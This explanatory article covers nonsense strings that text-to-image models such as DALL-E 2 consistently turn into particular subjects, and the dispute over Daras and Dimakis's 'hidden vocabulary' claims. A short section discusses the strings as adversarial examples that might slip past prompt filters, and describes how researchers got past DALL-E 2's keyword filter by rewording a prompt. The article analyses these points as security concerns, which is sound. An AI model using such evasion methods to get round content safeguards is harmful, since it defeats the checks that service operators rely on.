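# Nonsense words that text-to-image models treat as meaningful

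## How does a text-to-image model turn a typed word into a picture?

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a typed description. Some of these models repeatedly draw the same kind of thing for a word that doesn't exist in any language. For example, Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often drew birds for the string "Apoploe vesrreaitais".

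Text-to-image models such as DALL-E 2 convert the prompt, the text a user types, into numbers rather than looking up its words in a dictionary. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into fragments, and a text encoder turns the fragments into lists of numbers. An image network then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those numbers, until it produces a picture.

### Cutting the prompt into tokens

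A neural network needs numbers as input, so its designers give it a fixed list of text units, called tokens, with a number for each. A list of whole words works poorly because people keep typing words that are not on it. Translation programs had this problem in 2015, when their vocabularies typically stopped at 30,000 to 50,000 words. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed it by adapting byte pair encoding, a compression technique from 1994, to words. With this method, common words are single tokens and rarer words are built from tokens that are fragments of words.

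A program builds the list by counting. It starts with single letters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a body of text, joins that pair into a new unit, and counts again. Take a tiny invented corpus in which "bird" occurs 6 times, "birds" 4 times, "third" 5 times and "herds" 3 times. The letters r and d stand side by side in all four words, 18 times in total, and no other pair is as common. The first three rounds go like this:

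| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + d | 18 | rd |
| 2 | i + rd | 15 | ird |
| 3 | b + ird | 10 | bird |

After round 3 "bird" is a single token, while the rarer "herds" still comes apart into h, e, rd and s. Now type a word that the corpus lacks, say "stirdebs". The tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the same merges in the same order, which gives s, t, ird, e, b, s. The word is gibberish, but it contains a piece that otherwise occurs only in "bird", "birds" and "third". (Real tokenizers also mark the ends of words, so "ird" at the end of a word and "ird" in the middle count as different tokens.)

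Sennrich and colleagues wanted unseen words to be split into smaller pieces. In their toy example, the corpus lacks the word "lower", and the tokenizer splits it into "low" and "er", which a translation program can work with. But the procedure doesn't check whether the pieces form a real word, so it applies the same merges to rare English words, misspellings and nonsense.

A letter that never occurred in the corpus still has no token. In an example from Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, the corpus lacks the letter m, so "mug" becomes an "unknown" marker followed by "ug". Starting from bytes instead of letters solves this problem. Computers store all text as bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that begins with all 256 can spell any string in any script. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, no word then needs the unknown marker.

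CLIP, the OpenAI model whose text encoder matters most for what follows, uses this byte-based kind of tokenizer. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives the vocabulary size as 49,152 and states that the tokenizer first converts all text to lower case. The copy of CLIP's code in the software library Towhee puts every byte value into the vocabulary before adding any merges, so the tokenizer can encode any word, though some words take more tokens than others.

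### The text encoder and its embeddings

CLIP has two halves, one for text and one for images. The software adds a marker to each end of the prompt before the text half processes it. Each token's number then selects a list of numbers learned in training, and a stack of layers (12 in the base version) adjusts each list according to the tokens that come before it. Because the closing marker comes last, its list depends on every earlier token. After one more rescaling, this list becomes the text's embedding, which summarizes the whole text.

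All of these steps are arithmetic that works on any sequence of tokens. The encoder gives "stirdebs" an embedding in the same space as the one for "sparrow", and it has no special output for strings that aren't words.

To compare two embeddings, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of each list. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3):

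- the products add up to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24
- each list has length √(3² + 4²) = 5
- the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

A value of 1 would mean that the vectors point in exactly the same direction. If b were (4, −3), the products would cancel and the result would be 0, meaning the vectors would be at a right angle. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so doubling a to (6, 8) still gives 0.96. Real embeddings have many more entries. The image embeddings in DALL-E 2's version of CLIP have 1,024.

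### How CLIP learned to match captions to pictures

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text, in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the program computed the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption, then adjusted both halves of CLIP to raise the scores of the real pairs and lower the scores of the mismatched ones. Each batch contained 32,768 real pairs and produced more than a billion mismatched ones.

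Write s(i, j) for the cosine similarity of picture i and caption j. The quantity that training tries to make small is, for picture i,

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a scale factor that training also sets. The fraction is close to 1 only if the right caption scores well above all the others. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each caption to all the pictures, and the final loss is the average of the two.

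The result is one shared space in which photographs of birds and texts about birds have similar embeddings. But the formula only concerns captions in the data. It does not directly constrain the embedding of any other string, or reward keeping nonsense away from meaningful text.

### Captions in other languages

OpenAI searched mainly for English text. Radford and colleagues looked for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The core of the query list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. Text in other languages could still get through, because many names and short words occur in several languages, and a caption that included one query could contain anything else. Millière (2022) notes in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that datasets scraped from the internet often include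 captions in various languages even when nobody set out to collect them.

Stable Diffusion, the other image generator discussed here, was trained on public data. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) collected images from a web archive along with their alt-text, the description a web page supplies in case an image fails to load. An automatic language detector sorted the pairs into 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion with no clear language, often names of products or places. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on the English pairs. But such detectors make mistakes, and *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) points out that a single web caption can mix languages within one sentence. Some French or German therefore gets through an English filter.

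(The same dataset gives a feel for real cosine similarities. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded English pairs whose picture and caption scored below 0.28 on an existing CLIP model. So 0.3 between a picture and a text can be a perfectly decent match, and nobody should read these scores as percentages.)

*Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023) tested how much of other languages CLIP had picked up. It translated the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, into 100 languages. CLIP's answer for each photograph was the label with the highest cosine similarity to it. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models was right 63.35% of the time with English labels, 21.08% with French, 16.98% with Spanish, 15.83% with German, 15.55% with Italian, 1.85% with Chinese and 0.54% with Russian. The translations into these languages cover 738 to 885 of the categories,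 so blind guessing would score well under 1%.

Similar spelling may explain part of these results. Geigle and colleagues removed labels that were identical to an English word for the same thing, but a near-match such as French "gorille" would still pass. The gap between the languages in Latin script and the two in other scripts is also what one would expect if similar spelling helped. Foreign captions in the data and fragments shared between related words probably both contribute. Whatever the cause, an encoder that OpenAI trained on supposedly English captions attaches some visual meaning to French, Spanish, German and Italian words.

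### From noise to a picture

The image part of DALL-E 2 and of Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, the program takes a picture, adds a random amount of noise, and asks a network to predict what the noise was, given the noisy picture and the caption. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work on which Stable Diffusion rests, write the error as

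‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise the program added, z_t is the noisy picture at noise level t, y is the caption, τ_θ(y) is the text encoder's output for that caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of ε. The encoder τ_θ is unrelated to the scale factor τ above. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time.

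Most systems also amplify the prompt's influence, with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During part of the training the caption is missing, so the network learns to predict noise with and without one. At each step of generation the program computes both predictions and moves further in the direction in which they differ:

prediction used = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

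Guidance multiplies any slight effect an embedding has on the picture, including the embedding of a nonsense word. The example code in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* sets the guidance scale, w, to 7.5.

Stable Diffusion uses a separate network to compress a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 points with four numbers each, which is 48 times fewer numbers, and it removes noise on that grid. The text comes in through cross-attention. At several levels, the network computes how relevant each token is to each region of the picture and passes information from the tokens to that region accordingly. According to CompVis, Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder's full output, one list of numbers per token, rather than the single summary embedding. *CoCoNO*, a 2024 paper on choosing better starting noise, maps this attention for a prompt with a cow and a buffalo, and each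 animal's token is most active where that animal appears.

The first version of Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP model as its text encoder, and this encoder stayed fixed while the image network was being trained. According to Stability AI's *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*, version 2 uses a different encoder, OpenCLIP-ViT/H, so it converts the same string into different numbers.

DALL-E 2 has an extra stage in between. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe a network they call the prior, which takes the caption and its CLIP text embedding and produces a CLIP image embedding, the kind of list that CLIP's other half would compute from an actual picture. A second network, the decoder, then makes a picture to fit that image embedding. In symbols, with x for the picture, y for the caption and z for the image embedding:

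P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y)

The first factor is the decoder, which can also receive the caption directly, and the second is the prior. The decoder produces an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, and two more networks enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side without using the caption. Even for a nonsense word, the prior therefore has to produce a definite image embedding before the decoder can generate an image.

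The extra step of predicting an image embedding improves the pictures only modestly. Ramesh and colleagues compared a small version of the full system with a decoder that worked from text embeddings alone. People preferred the full system 57% of the time for realism and 53% for how well the picture matched the caption, so a good deal of what ends up in the picture is already available in the text embedding.

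### The seed

Neither system has a step for rejecting a prompt. The noise removal runs for a set number of steps, and whatever is on the grid at the end becomes the picture. Every string gets an embedding, so the model will produce an image for any string unless the company that runs the service uses a filter to block the prompt before it reaches the model.

Two pictures from one prompt differ because of the seed, the random noise each starts from. Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into exactly the same numbers for both pictures, so with the other settings held fixed, the seed accounts for the whole difference. In DALL-E 2, chance also enters in the prior, which in its diffusion version samples two candidate image embeddings and keeps the one that better matches the text. Two DALL-E 2 pictures from one prompt therefore share a text embedding but usually not an image embedding.

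This is why anyone testing a nonsense word needs more than one picture. A single bird could be an accident of the noise, but if birds appear with many different seeds, the cause has to lie in the text embedding or in what the trained networks tend to do with it. Guidance strength also affects the test. When Ramesh and colleagues raised it for GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model, on a prompt about a vase of roses, the pictures converged on similar colours, sizes and camera angles. Matching pictures are therefore weaker evidence of a strong link between word and image when guidance is high.

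## What was reported about DALL-E 2's "hidden vocabulary"?

At the end of May 2022, Giannis Daras, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, claimed on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had a secret language. The thread went viral, and press reports followed, including Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*. Daras had done the work with Alexandros Dimakis, a professor there, and the two posted a short paper in June.

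"Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2" claimed that certain nonsense words consistently produce the same kind of picture. It also claimed that such words appear in the garbled writing inside DALL-E 2's own images, and that this writing often fits the subject of the image. The second claim is stranger because, although DALL-E 2 has to draw something for every string, there is no obvious reason why garbled writing in a picture of two farmers should work as a prompt for vegetables.

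### Why the writing was garbled

DALL-E 2 was bad at spelling words in its images, as its makers, Ramesh and colleagues, had pointed out. They gave the prompt "A sign that says deep learning" as an example and suggested two causes. CLIP's embedding may not record exactly how the writing in a picture is spelled. Byte pair encoding also hides the letters of the prompt from the network, since a common word reaches it as a single number. The network can then learn to draw a word only if the training images show each of its tokens written out.

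Low resolution probably made the problem worse. The decoder produces images 64 pixels wide, so a 20-character caption spanning the image gets about three pixels per character. The networks that enlarge the image then have to turn those smudges into crisp letters without access to the prompt.

*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) describes another early test, which used fourteen difficult prompts, including one about Supreme Court justices playing baseball against the FBI. Some of the resulting pictures contained captions, and these too were all gibberish. Marcus and his co-authors treated this as a known failing and did not investigate it further, whereas Daras and Dimakis used the gibberish as prompts.

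### The read-back method

Daras and Dimakis could not look inside DALL-E 2. According to Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language*, they could only send it prompts and look at the pictures. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a subject and ask for an image that should contain writing about it.
2. Read the letters in the image by eye and type them out.
3. Use the typed string as a new prompt and see whether the pictures have a subject in common.

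For vegetables, the prompts in the first step took three forms, with some variation. They asked for a book with the word "vegetables" on its cover or pages, a subtitled conversation between two people about vegetables, or the word "vegetables" in ten languages.

Daras and Dimakis's main example started from the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." They read one piece of writing in the resulting image as "Vicootes" and another as "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When they used "Vicootes" as a prompt, DALL-E 2 produced images of vegetables, mostly served in dishes. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds. They interpreted the conversation as being about birds getting at the farmers' vegetables.

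"Vicootes" is decent evidence that DALL-E 2's garbled writing describes the scene around it, because the original prompt had named vegetables before anyone read the string. The bird string is much weaker evidence, because nobody had asked for birds and Daras and Dimakis found the connection after seeing the pictures. Bugs, cows, rain or a market stall would have fit a story about two farmers just as well. The bird string may well still show that nonsense can produce consistent pictures.

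Vice quotes another of the paper's cleaner examples, in which the prompt "An image of the word airplane" often leads to gibberish that frequently produces airplanes when used as a prompt.

### Combinations, styles and whales

As another test of whether the strings behave like words, Daras and Dimakis combined two of them in a sentence. They used the bird string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", and a second string that sometimes produced images of bugs or pests. The prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced pictures of birds eating bugs. They reported that such combinations worked only sometimes.

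This was the most striking picture in the thread, but it is hard to know how much the sentence structure contributed. The verb was ordinary English, and a bird eating a bug is the obvious thing for a picture of the two to show. Marcus and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 was good at including the things a prompt named but poor at relating them correctly. When they asked for a donkey and an octopus holding the two ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it, every picture included roughly the right things, but none got more than one of the relations right. In the birds-and-bugs picture, the two strings could therefore have each added an animal, and DALL-E 2 could have defaulted to the usual relation between them. A prompt with the two strings swapped would have been more informative, since pictures of bugs eating birds are rare.

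Another test changed the style. The prompt "Painting of Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced a painting of a bird, and Daras and Dimakis reported that the string worked across diverse styles. This suggests that the string affects a picture's subject separately from its style, as the word "bird" would. In describing these results, however, they widened the string's meaning from birds to "something that flies". That fairly describes what they saw, but it also makes the claim easier to confirm, because a picture of a flying insect now counts as support.

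Daras and Dimakis also looked at whether the writing in an image fits the scene it came from. They gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "Two whales talking about food, with subtitles" and read the writing in the image as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea". When they used that text as a prompt, the model returned pictures that *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes as seafood. This fits well with the original prompt, which mentioned both food and sea animals. Like the vegetables, the seafood matched something Daras and Dimakis had specified beforehand.

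### Reading letters by eye

The weakest step is reading the text in the generated images. Many of the characters were distorted, so Daras and Dimakis had to work out by hand what they were, according to The Batch. If someone misreads a real word, others can correct the mistake by checking the standard spelling. These readings had nothing to be checked against, because the image network had produced letter-like shapes that were not based on any typed text.

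The thread and the paper spell some of the published strings differently, and Daras's project page keeps the thread's versions. It gives the whales' writing as "Wa ch zod rea", without the "ahaakes" that appears in the paper. The page mostly spells the bird string "Apoploe vesrreaitais" but once spells it "Apoploe vesrreaitars".

These are different prompts to a text encoder. Changing one letter can change how the tokenizer splits the end of a word, and dropping "ahaakes" removes its tokens from the middle of the prompt. If both versions of the whale string produce seafood, the exact letters matter less than the idea of a vocabulary suggests, and a fragment shared by both versions is probably triggering the seafood images. If only one version does, anyone who copied the other from the thread or the paper was testing the wrong string.

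Reading by eye also leaves a lot of choice. Someone reading a smudged line can type all or part of it, and can try an "i" where an "r" didn't work. Analytics India Magazine reports that Daras and Dimakis selected words from the writing and ran different pieces of it until they found ones that worked.

Suppose a nonsense string has a 10% chance of producing pictures that a reader would accept as related to farming. Someone who tries ten strings then has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that seems to fit. Searching this way can make the writing appear to match the scene when there is no link between them.

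The amount of searching can't explain everything, though. Once someone has chosen a string, each new picture generated from it is a fresh test, and luck in finding the string would not make later pictures show birds. The searching therefore casts more doubt on the link between the writing in a picture and its scene than on the claim that some strings consistently produce the same subject.

### How often the strings worked

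Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that their method did not always work and that some of the writing produced random images when they fed it back as a prompt. They warned that finding robust strings took a lot of experimentation. The bug string produced bugs in only about half of the images. According to The Batch, the other half showed an apparently random assortment of other creatures. "Some kind of animal" would describe these results better than "bugs".

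The bird string was the paper's strongest example. According to The Batch, it produced images of birds or other flying creatures in most attempts, but the number of attempts was unspecified, and the paper has only a few quantitative results.

The figure of "about half" for the bug string is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. DALL-E 2 returned ten images per prompt by default when Marcus and colleagues used it. If five images in one such set showed bugs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 81%. If 50 out of 100 did, it would run from about 40% to 60%.

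The tests with farmers, whales and styles also didn't compare the strings from DALL-E 2's images with other nonsense. To show that those strings are special, one would want to count how often nonsense of similar length that had never appeared in an image also gives consistent subjects. This matters because DALL-E 2's pictures for a single prompt tended to resemble each other anyway, at least in style. In every example that Marcus and colleagues tried, all ten pictures for a prompt shared one artistic style, usually one the prompt hadn't asked for, such as that of early nineteenth-century cartoons.

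Outsiders had little ability to investigate the reported vocabulary in June 2022. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* noted that only a handful of researchers and creative professionals had access to DALL-E 2, and that people share only a selection of their images publicly. Even users with access could not examine the model's code.

### From "secret language" to "hidden vocabulary"

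The paper quickly drew criticism. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied that his best guess was random chance, and Daras and Dimakis later answered with their own counts. Rachael Tatman, a language technology educator, thought the paper helpfully illustrated how easily people see language in things. Daras and Dimakis thanked both of them, among others, and replaced "secret language" with "hidden vocabulary".

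The new name is a weaker claim, because a vocabulary only needs strings that go with particular things, while a language also needs a way to combine them. The one sentence shown took its verb and word order from English. The Conversation also preferred "vocabulary", but cautioned that even this was uncertain. Millière thought "hidden vocabulary" might still be misleading, because most of the garbled writing in DALL-E 2's images has no reliable link to anything. Daras's project page still refers to the "DALLE-2 language".

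The paper later appeared as a poster at the NeurIPS 2022 Workshop on Score-Based Methods, held in New Orleans on 2 December 2022 alongside one of the main machine learning conferences. (Score-based methods include diffusion models.) In their *call for papers* (2022), the workshop's organizers asked for four-page papers and promised double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Reviewers did not have to read appendices.

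Acceptance by the workshop means that the work passed some peer review, which it had not done when the press covered it in June. The workshop version doesn't seem to add new evidence. Daras and Dimakis submitted the same abstract as in June, with the same bird and bug strings and no mention of further experiments or counts.

### The CLIP conjecture and the warning about filters

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that their strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder. An adversarial example is an input that makes a neural network respond in a way no person would expect. The classic case is a photograph with a few pixels changed so that it looks the same to people but an image classifier labels it differently. Here the input would be a string that means nothing to people but has an embedding close to that of "birds". Its cosine similarity to "birds" should be higher than to unrelated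 words such as "boats" or "chairs".

This idea can be tested, and later work on CLIP is relevant to it. But it would explain only the last step of the read-back method, in which a string produces a picture. Attackers usually search for adversarial examples, whereas these strings appeared in images that DALL-E 2 had made for another purpose. If the writing does tend to match the scene, we would also need to explain why the image network draws strings that the text encoder links to the right subject.

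Daras and Dimakis warned that gibberish might get past prompt filters. They also argued that absurd prompts with consistent results should lower people's confidence in large generative models generally, whether or not anyone misuses them.

DALL-E 2's filter at the time gave some support to the warning. When Marcus and colleagues asked for a donkey playing tug-of-war with an octopus, the system rejected the prompt, apparently because "tug-of-war" contains "war". They got their pictures by describing the same game without that word. A filter that matches letters this way will block some harmless prompts and has nothing to match in a nonsense word.

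The read-back method is a poor way to get around a filter, however. Millière did not consider it particularly concerning, because it offers no reliable way to find a string for a chosen subject. It also begins with a prompt that names the subject in plain English, which a filter would normally block. Someone could still find a string for a blocked subject by accident, as when a prompt about vegetables led to a string for birds, but they would have to recognize it among many strings that produce nothing in particular.

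## How reproducible are the mappings?

Within days of Daras's thread, other people with access to DALL-E 2 tried the strings. The bird string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", produced birds even for the best-known critic. The other strings were much less reproducible, and some of the people who looked into them doubted that the writing in DALL-E 2's pictures was related to the scene around it.

### Hilton's reruns

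One critic, Benjamin Hilton, who worked at the London non-profit 80,000 Hours, argued that a string that works like a word should keep its meaning when the rest of the prompt changes, such as when the user asks for another style. He tested this with "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", the string associated with bugs. When he added "3d render", he got sea-related things instead of bugs, as Sankaran reported in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests* (2022). Vice described these pictures as undersea creatures and rocks. When he added "cartoons", he got grandmothers, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*.

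On its own, the bug string produced bugs in about half of the images. If adding "cartoons" made no difference, a set of ten images would contain no bugs only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Ten images of grandmothers would therefore mean that the word had changed the subject as well as the style. However, the press reports don't give the number of images. Daras and Dimakis had got cartoon birds from "An image of a cartoon apoploe vesrreaitais". The two results concern different strings, so both may well be right.

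Hilton also reran the prompt about two whales discussing food. Felton (2022), in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, reports that the first few pictures contained no readable text and Hilton kept generating until one did. He read it as "Evve waeles", which he took to be either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". Hilton thought Daras got lucky when his whale prompt produced a string that gave pictures of food.

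One rerun is weak evidence, and Hilton had to pick his picture out of several. But it does show that the prompt doesn't always produce the same string. It also suggests that some strings might work as prompts simply because they are misspellings of the subject.

Hilton made an exception for the bird string. He agreed that it produced birds every time, called this "definitely weird", and said there was "for sure something to this". Because he was trying to disprove the claim, his result is stronger evidence than another example from the people who made it. The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested, since both accepted that at least one nonsense string had a stable subject. They disagreed about whether the writing in the pictures meant anything.

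### Different writing every time

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) made the same distinction in a thread of 31 May. He wrote that the bird result was not a hoax, but that its connection to DALL-E 2's garbled writing was spurious. The writing somewhat resembles what the user asked for but differs each time, so Bach regarded the "secret words" as random strings. He added that random strings can point to consistent regions of the embedding space, so using one as a prompt may repeatedly produce the same kind of picture.

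If Bach is right, strings that someone typed by banging on a keyboard should do about as well as strings from DALL-E 2's pictures.

(His account of the mechanism is a little off. He describes a search that adjusts the picture until its measured similarity to the text peaks, whereas DALL-E 2 removes noise in a set number of steps. The argument doesn't depend on this.)

*Reading tea leaves*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, tried the comparison informally. It used DALL-E 2 to generate pictures likely to contain writing, then used that writing as new prompts. It also tried "wltlttf", a garbled paint colour name from an early neural network unrelated to DALL-E 2. That string also produced a crisp, identifiable set of images, so clear pictures alone don't distinguish DALL-E 2's own gibberish from gibberish produced elsewhere.

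The strings from pictures gave mixed results:

| Scene requested | String read from the picture | What the string produced |
|---|---|---|
| A message in tea leaves | Te at Ecnge | Cups of tea, tea growing in mountains, a stork |
| Lucky Charms marshmallow shapes | lramioicss | One picture with marshmallows, five more with collections of food |
| Lucky Charms marshmallow shapes | crammmuts | All food, often in small round pieces or in bowls |
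| A list of common mammals | cnlomeno | Pieces of food, grand architecture |
| A list of common mammals | Callmas | Snails, pinecones, walnuts |

The author guessed that the writing is not random, but she said the experiments were neither systematic nor statistically significant. Some of the matches have an obvious explanation. "Te at Ecnge" starts with most of the word "tea", and the mammal picture also contained "Commmals" and "Almals", which are close to "common" and "mammals".

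Food came up often, which is more interesting. It appeared with the cereal prompt, where it fits, but also with the mammals and with a robot saying something profound about language. Another attempt at the tea leaves led to energy drinks and plates of food. If DALL-E 2 tends to draw food for nonsense in general, then it is less impressive that "Vicootes" produced dishes of vegetables and the whales' string produced seafood.

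Aaron Snoswell wrote in The Conversation that removing single characters from the gibberish words seemed to corrupt the images in very specific ways. This suggests that different parts of a string contribute different things to the picture, roughly as one would expect from an encoder that works on fragments of words. If the whole string were one arbitrary label, deleting a letter should produce an unrelated picture. Snoswell gave no examples or counts, so his observation is more a reason to run an experiment than a finding. He also noted that the gibberish words did not necessarily combine into coherent pictures.

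### The reply of 3 June

Daras answered the critics in another thread on 3 June 2022, this time with success rates. To show that the whales were not a lucky accident, he gave a new example in which the prompt "Two men talking about soccer, with subtitles" had produced the word "tiboer". Used as a prompt, "tiboer" gave sports in about 4 of 10 images, as Sankaran also reports. Daras reported about the same rate for two more strings, "doitcdces" and "comafuruder", and 10 out of 10 for the bird string.

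These figures are rough because they come from so few images. Four hits in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 74% (the 95% confidence interval), and ten in ten with any rate above about 69%. The two intervals barely overlap, so the bird string does seem distinctly more reliable than the others.

Daras also accepted part of Hilton's criticism. He wrote that the vocabulary seemed robust in prompts he classed as easy, sometimes in neutral ones, and not in hard ones. HotHardware quotes him explaining that the strings may leave the generator with low confidence, so that small changes to the prompt push it in random directions. He said "Vicootes" means vegetables in some contexts but not in others.

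It is reasonable to suppose that a nonsense string fails when the prompt is hard, but "hard" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the outcome. If a prompt counts as hard because the string failed in it, no failure can count against the hypothesis. Running an ordinary word through the same prompts would give a separate measure of difficulty. If "bug" still produces bugs in a 3D render and the nonsense string for bugs doesn't, the string is more fragile than the word.

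His other answer was that an adversarial attack doesn't have to work every time. He wrote that a system that behaves unpredictably in even one case out of ten is still a massive security and interpretability issue. He is right about security, because an attacker can try again. But the argument does little to support the claim that the nonsense words have meanings. If a subject appears in 10% of the images DALL-E 2 makes from nonsense prompts, a string with no special link to that subject would still produce it one time in ten.

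### How surprising is four in ten?

Whether 4 in 10 is meaningful depends on how common the subject is, how many subjects would have counted as a match, and how many strings people tried. Nobody published these figures, so the following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose sports fill 5% of the images that DALL-E 2 makes for nonsense prompts, and treat each image as a separate draw. The probability of exactly k sports pictures in a set of ten is

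P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten images are the hits. This gives 0.599 for no hits, 0.315 for one, 0.075 for two and 0.010 for three. Together these come to 0.999, which leaves a probability of about 0.001 for four or more. For a single string and a subject named in advance, 4 in 10 would be strong evidence.

Now suppose that people try 50 strings and would accept any of 20 subjects, each making up 5% of the images. They then have 50 × 20 = 1,000 chances for a match, each with a probability of about 0.001, so they should expect about one false "word". The chance of finding at least one is about 65%.

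The subject was wide open for the bird string. It was much narrower for "tiboer", because the original prompt named soccer, although "sports" is broader than soccer. But this kind of luck can't explain ten out of ten, because the probability for one string and one subject is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, and a thousand chances would raise it only to about one in ten billion.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed 5%. The AI Weirdness results make it at least conceivable that 20% of the images for nonsense prompts show food. If so, a string with no link to food would produce four or more food pictures in ten about 12% of the time, and someone who tried eight such strings would expect about one of them to do so.

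The assumption of separate draws is a bigger problem because all ten images come from the same string and therefore share one text embedding. They reflect what that string tends to produce, which may differ greatly from the average over all nonsense prompts.

Suppose that accidents of spelling place every nonsense string near two of the 20 subjects in the embedding space, and that DALL-E 2 draws each of the two half of the time. Averaged over many strings, each subject still fills 5% of the images. But for either of a string's two subjects, the probability that at least four of its ten images show that subject is now 0.83. The same 50 strings would give about 83 matches instead of one. Even with the subject fixed in advance as sports, one string in twelve would pass, so someone who tested a dozen strings from soccer pictures should expect to find about one like "tiboer".

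In this hypothetical case, the strings would have stable subjects, so Hilton's "random chance" would be wrong about the pictures, though right about the link between the writing and the scene. This is Bach's position, and the published counts don't rule it out.

### How consistent is random nonsense?

*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) measured reproducibility in another model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, using three kinds of nonsense: 200 words built from English sound clusters such as "cr-" and "-oid", 100 random pronounceable strings such as "diwoz", and 50 unpronounceable ones such as "nkblq". Four known words, including "mushroom" and "goblin", served as a comparison. The model generated 16 images for each word or string from the prompt "a ...", using the same 16 seeds each time, for a total of 5,664 images.

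To measure consistency, Fraser computed a CLIP embedding for every image and found its nearest neighbour, the other image with the most similar embedding. A string's score is the share of its 16 images whose nearest neighbour came from the same string.

| Kind of string | Number | Mean score | Median score | Strings scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from English sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 |
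| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 |
| Random, unpronounceable | 50 | 0.141 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Known words | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 1 |

Fraser was mainly interested in the gap between the built words and the random ones, but the random strings matter more for the dispute about DALL-E 2. If strings had no influence on the pictures, an image's nearest neighbour would come from the same string about 0.3% of the time, because only 15 of the other 5,663 images share its string. The random, unpronounceable strings averaged 14%, roughly fifty times as much. More than half of them scored at or near zero, so their pictures had little in common, but a minority gave pictures that clearly belong together and accounted for most of the average.

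One of the unpronounceable strings, "wtxmtb", scored 16 out of 16. Fraser treats this as a probable quirk of the tokenizer and adds that a 2% rate would produce about one spurious hit in 50 strings. But the 2% comes from that same hit, so the argument is circular. With a baseline of 0.3% per image, chance would almost never produce 16 out of 16. It is much more likely that Stable Diffusion has a stable response to this string, as DALL-E 2 had to the bird string.

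Both of the random pronounceable strings with perfect scores were real words. "Gopis" are the milkmaids devoted to Krishna, and "coxen" matches the name of Coxen's fig parrot, an Australian bird. Before looking at the pictures, anyone who invents strings at random should check them against more than an English dictionary.

### Default images

A model can also produce consistent pictures for a word it has no particular association with. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied this in Midjourney, a commercial image generator, in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They use the term "default images" for near-identical pictures that a model returns for many unrelated prompts. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird where a hat would be.

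Researchers wrote 130 prompts that a user might plausibly enter but that were unlikely to have appeared often in Midjourney's training data. These included invented names ("Kirk Kirkson"), garbled words ("tractoajrte"), web addresses, and ordinary words in Finnish and Tagalog. The researchers looked up each prompt in a search tool covering more than 5.8 billion image-caption pairs and preferred those that were rare or absent. Midjourney made four images per prompt from one fixed seed, and two of the researchers sorted the 520 images by eye. They found ten default images, each of which could appear in response to several unrelated prompts. A single prompt could also produce several different default images.

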